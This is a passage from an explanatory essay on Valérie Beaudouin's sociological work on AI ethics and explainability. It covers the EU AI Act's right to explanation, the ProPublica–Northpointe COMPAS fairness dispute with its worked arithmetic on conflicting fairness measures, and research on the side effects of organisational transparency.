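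In practice, though, the right may be of little use yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that reached the market before the new starting date only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date onwards. Read literally, this exempts every such system in use in December 2026, because the starting date is still in the future and no system can have changed since then. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply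 by 2 August 2030 in any case. The recital on this grace period mostly concerns product design and certification, so a court might decline to apply the grace period to a simple duty to explain. Until a court does so, an applicant would be unwise to rely on article 86.

If a program automatically refuses an applicant, the applicant can already use the GDPR, as the Austrian customer did. Applicants are in a weaker position if a loan officer refuses them after looking at an AI score, and they may have to wait until the end of 2027 or longer. In August 2026, the lawyer Jade Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that the European Parliament was still considering a separate regulation that would amend the GDPR.

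## What does her sociological work show about AI ethics in practice?

French and EU law set out what people are entitled to know about an algorithm, but it takes fieldwork to find out what designers and organisations do with such demands. In 2022, Beaudouin and Julia Velkovska invited other researchers to investigate this, with "AI ethics" itself as the object of study. In their call for papers, they describe it as a catch-all term (« mot valise ») that the AI community built up to cover the whole "social" side of its technology. It includes the biases and stereotypes that systems absorb from training data, the opacity of automated decisions (which is where explainability comes in), surveillance, and the manipulation of opinions and behaviour.

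These problems have little in common besides the technology, and solving one can make another worse. For instance, detailed logs reduce opacity but increase surveillance. Grouping the problems under a single label makes such conflicts easier to overlook.

### From principles to indicators

Beaudouin and Velkovska write that the first to raise the alarm were people who worked on the technology, among them the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The media passed on the warnings and sometimes distorted them. Think tanks, expert groups and large digital companies then wrote reports to inform or steer lawmakers, and by 2020 there were more than a hundred of these reports. France's pilot committee on digital ethics, created in 2019, started with chatbots, self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis.

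Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 AI ethics documents in 2019. In *L'injonction à la transparence*, the management researchers Vuarin and Steyer (2023) report that transparency was the most common principle. It appeared in 73 documents, against 68 for justice and fairness and 47 for privacy. These counts show which principles organisations are willing to endorse, but not whether anyone changed any software.

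Beaudouin and Velkovska thought field studies were relatively rare, so they planned an issue of the journal *Réseaux* to supply some. One strand would cover who makes the arguments in public debate and what part those arguments play in the media, politics and science. The other would follow real systems from design to use. Here they wanted to know what "translation" designers use to turn a moral principle into a statistical indicator.

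Suppose a bank promises to treat men and women fairly. Its engineers could measure this by comparing approval rates, or the rates at which approved borrowers repay. The bank may pass one test and fail the other, so whoever picks the indicator also makes a moral choice, perhaps without noticing.

The programme of the 2024 EHESS study day on the issue contains a sharper version of their argument. It presents AI ethics as a "response" that the AI community itself proposed, both to guard against risks and to steer regulation. This claim about motives seems more plausible for a company's ethics charter than for O'Neil, who wrote a book attacking the harmful use of algorithms.

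Beaudouin had also helped write a similar document, the English report of 2020, in which she and her eight co-authors argued for regulation and suggested scoring the costs of explanation as low, medium or high. This scoring also translates a principle into an indicator, and a sociologist following the 2022 programme could reasonably study it that way.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Beaudouin and Winston Maxwell wrote their own article in the issue about the dispute between ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS. Cairn.info's author page for Maxwell gives the article's English subtitle as "Ethics of AI in Action". The call for papers had mentioned COMPAS as a system to follow from design to use, whereas the study-day programme put the article under "Controversies". Both descriptions fit, since much of the dispute was about how to measure fairness numerically. The arguments in the dispute are those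 of the journalists, the company and the academics who took part, and it would be wrong to quote them as Beaudouin and Maxwell's conclusions.

The controversy over Northpointe's scores began in May 2016 with ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. The company derived the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. The questions covered whether a parent had ever been to prison and how many of the defendant's friends took illegal drugs, but not race. Northpointe would not share its exact calculations, which it considered proprietary.

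The journalists tested the results without the formula. Through a public records request, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored by the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial scores and matched them with later criminal records. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the journalists counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The results below include reoffending rates calculated from ProPublica's counts.

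| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders with a low-risk score | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Predictive value: share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score, and white reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low one. After adjusting for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, the journalists calculated that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

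Northpointe replied in July 2016 that the algorithm predicted reoffending accurately regardless of race (Humerick, 2020, *Reprogramming Fairness*). The last row of the table supports the company's claim. A higher-risk score was about equally likely to be right for both groups and, if anything, slightly more likely to be right for Black defendants.

Academics then took up the argument. In October 2016, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues wrote in the *Washington Post* that the bias was "actually not that clear", in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. Theoretical computer scientists also responded with a paper on the impossibility of reconciling fairness criteria, according to *Note sur la controverse états-unienne à propos d’un algorithme de prévision*, a teaching note from the French engineering school ENPC.

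### Why both sides could be right

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Suppose there are two groups of 1,200 people, and 50% of the first group and 40% of the second will reoffend. A risk score works equally well for both groups in two respects. It flags 65% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

In the first group there are 600 future reoffenders, and the score flags 390 of them. Those 390 are 60% of everyone it flags in the group, so it must also flag 260 of the 600 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 43%.

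The second group has 480 future reoffenders, of whom the score flags 312. By the same reasoning, it wrongly flags 208 of the 720 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is only about 29%.

In general, if *p* is the share of people who reoffend, *v* the predictive value and *d* the share of reoffenders that the score detects, then:

false positive rate = *d* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

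If *v* and *d* are equal across the groups, the group with the higher *p* will have the higher false positive rate, unless the score is always right about the people it flags or detects nobody. A better-designed questionnaire could reduce the errors, but it could not equalise all three measures while any errors remained.

In the real data, COMPAS detected 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. If its detection rate and predictive value had been the same for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. On these data, the difference in reoffending rates therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the gap that ProPublica found.

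This doesn't show that the scores were fair. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend, so the predictive value is the natural measure for her. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, since a mistake could keep him in jail. Choosing between the measures means deciding which mistakes matter most, and Northpointe has no special authority to decide that. An *MIT Technology Review* article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, similarly argues that societies, and not only the companies that build such systems, should make the value judgements in them.

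Both sides also relied on an earlier translation that is just as debatable, of reoffending into something they could measure, because neither could observe it directly. ProPublica used arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% and 39% partly measure policing, and a score that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce the difference. ProPublica cites Canadian researchers who had studied another risk score and suggested that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. Its journalists also checked their record matching in 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75% of them.

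Computer scientists nevertheless adopted the Broward County data as a standard test for fairer algorithms. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, object that such datasets can contain many measurement biases and errors, and that researchers use them without accounting for how criminal justice works. On their account, data from a dispute about whom to lock up became a benchmark for reporting good performance. This use of the data is a very good example of what Beaudouin and Velkovska wanted sociologists to study.

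They are less fair to ProPublica in their call for papers. They quote its line "And it's biased against blacks" as an example of coverage that played on people's fears and distrust of machines, in the same passage as a headline about killer robots. ProPublica worded its claim bluntly, but it also published its method and tables, including the figures that helped Northpointe.

### What organisations do with explainability

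In the COMPAS debate, outsiders argued over a system, while three other articles in the issue deal with people who work on or with AI. Camille Girard-Chanudet studied the annotation of training data, which means labelling examples for a system to learn from. Her title quotes a worry that the algorithm is going to copy "our mistakes". Gérald Gaglio and Alain Loute examined AI detection software in radiology. Their abstract, on the site of the research group HR2S, describes four work settings and treats the introduction of the software as an experiment in which ethical issues emerge, even where nobody had formally set it up as one.

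Louis Vuarin and Véronique Steyer's article bears most directly on explanation, since it is about the principle of explainability and how organisations apply it. An organisation that has to apply this principle could be tempted to offer a performance indicator instead of an explanation. The two are easy to confuse because both can make people more confident in a system, but an indicator describes results over many cases. By ProPublica's count, for example, 61% of the people with a higher-risk COMPAS score went on to reoffend. A defendant who learns this still doesn't know why she scored 8, or whether someone entered the wrong number of previous arrests.

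This substitution could happen without bad faith. An engineer can calculate an accuracy rate in an afternoon and compare it with last month's, but there is no agreed measure of whether a loan officer has understood a neural network. Beaudouin and her co-authors had the same difficulty in 2020 when they tried to weigh the benefits of explanation.

In *L'injonction à la transparence*, a separate essay from April 2023, Vuarin and Steyer consider what may happen when regulators demand more openness. They see three possible benefits. An organisation may improve its systems because it expects an audit, it may start to see those systems as the people who could demand an audit would, and it can correct faults faster once someone finds them.

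They then describe three side effects. The first is concealment by disclosure, where an organisation can deliberately or accidentally release so much material that nobody finds the important part. The bank from the earlier examples would be doing something similar if it published every parameter of its lending model.

The second concerns knowledge that people can't put into words. Developers adjust a model partly through experience and trial and error, so an auditor would need to know which changes they rejected, and why, as well as those they made. If the organisation accepts only what staff can justify in writing, it may lose some of this expertise.

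Doubt is the third thing lost. Vuarin and Steyer imagine a technician who has an odd feeling that a result is wrong but cannot say why. Under pressure to account for everything, she may keep quiet, and the organisation would miss an early warning.

The essay reviews management research, some of it about nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and emergency medicine, so its claims about AI companies are predictions, not findings from inside them. Its argument about doubt could also support some forms of transparency. A rule requiring staff to record unexplained anomalies, for example, might protect the technician. Still, the essay identifies a kind of harm missing from the seven costs in the French text of 2020.

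### Is explanation a social relation?

This work suggests that an explanation is a relation between the people who design a system, those who use it and those whom it affects. In 2020, Beaudouin and her co-authors included the recipient among the factors that determine what a good explanation is. In 2022, she and Velkovska wanted to follow systems from design to use and study how designers take ethical issues into account and how people assess a system's uses against ethical criteria.

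But Beaudouin does not call explainability a social relation in the call for papers or in the French text of 2020. The earlier text defines it as a capacity to make information understandable, which is a property of a system or its documentation. A manual can have that property even if nobody reads it. Describing explainability as a social relation is a reasonable interpretation of her work, but it shouldn't be quoted as her definition.

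The interpretation is weakest on the people affected by algorithms. In the 2020 text, they appear mainly as recipients of explanations, and someone else decides what to tell them, taking into account their expertise and the time they have. In the English report's proposed procedure for risky systems, the operator and an independent body decide on the measures. The call for papers mentions users whose behaviour algorithms steer and designers who translate principles into indicators, but it has no separate question about how the people affected demand, understand or contest an explanation.

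"User" is also an awkward word for some of them. With COMPAS, the judge uses the score and the defendant bears the consequences. The defendant takes part by answering questions about his family and friends, but this only makes him a source of data, with no say in how his answers count. Journalists and academics did most of the arguing about fairness on his behalf.

Mentioning defendants more often would not fix this. Bordere (2024), in *Le pantin algorithmique, ou l'omniabsence du justiciable face à la numérisation*, finds that French legal scholars writing about the digitisation of justice frequently invoke the *justiciable*, the person subject to the courts, as a rhetorical tool or convenient pretext. To establish that explanation is a three-way relation, a researcher would need to watch defendants, patients or benefit claimants receive explanations and see whether they could get anything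 changed as a result.

### How later writers use this work

In the French communication journal *Les Enjeux de l'information et de la communication*, Da Silva and Farchy (2026) describe « éthique de l'IA » as a catch-all phrase for the social counterpart of the technology, covering questions about its uses, social consequences and legal regulation. Beaudouin and Velkovska listed the same elements in nearly the same words in the call for papers. Da Silva and Farchy also cite the comparison of 84 documents by Jobin and her colleagues, stressing that no single principle appears in all of them.

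In 2022, however, Beaudouin and Velkovska treated the label's meaning as something to investigate through fieldwork. They wanted to know who was using it and for what, whether lobbying, marketing or managing a design project. Da Silva and Farchy use the description that was the starting point for that fieldwork as a definition, writing that this is what the phrase « désormais » ("from now on") means.
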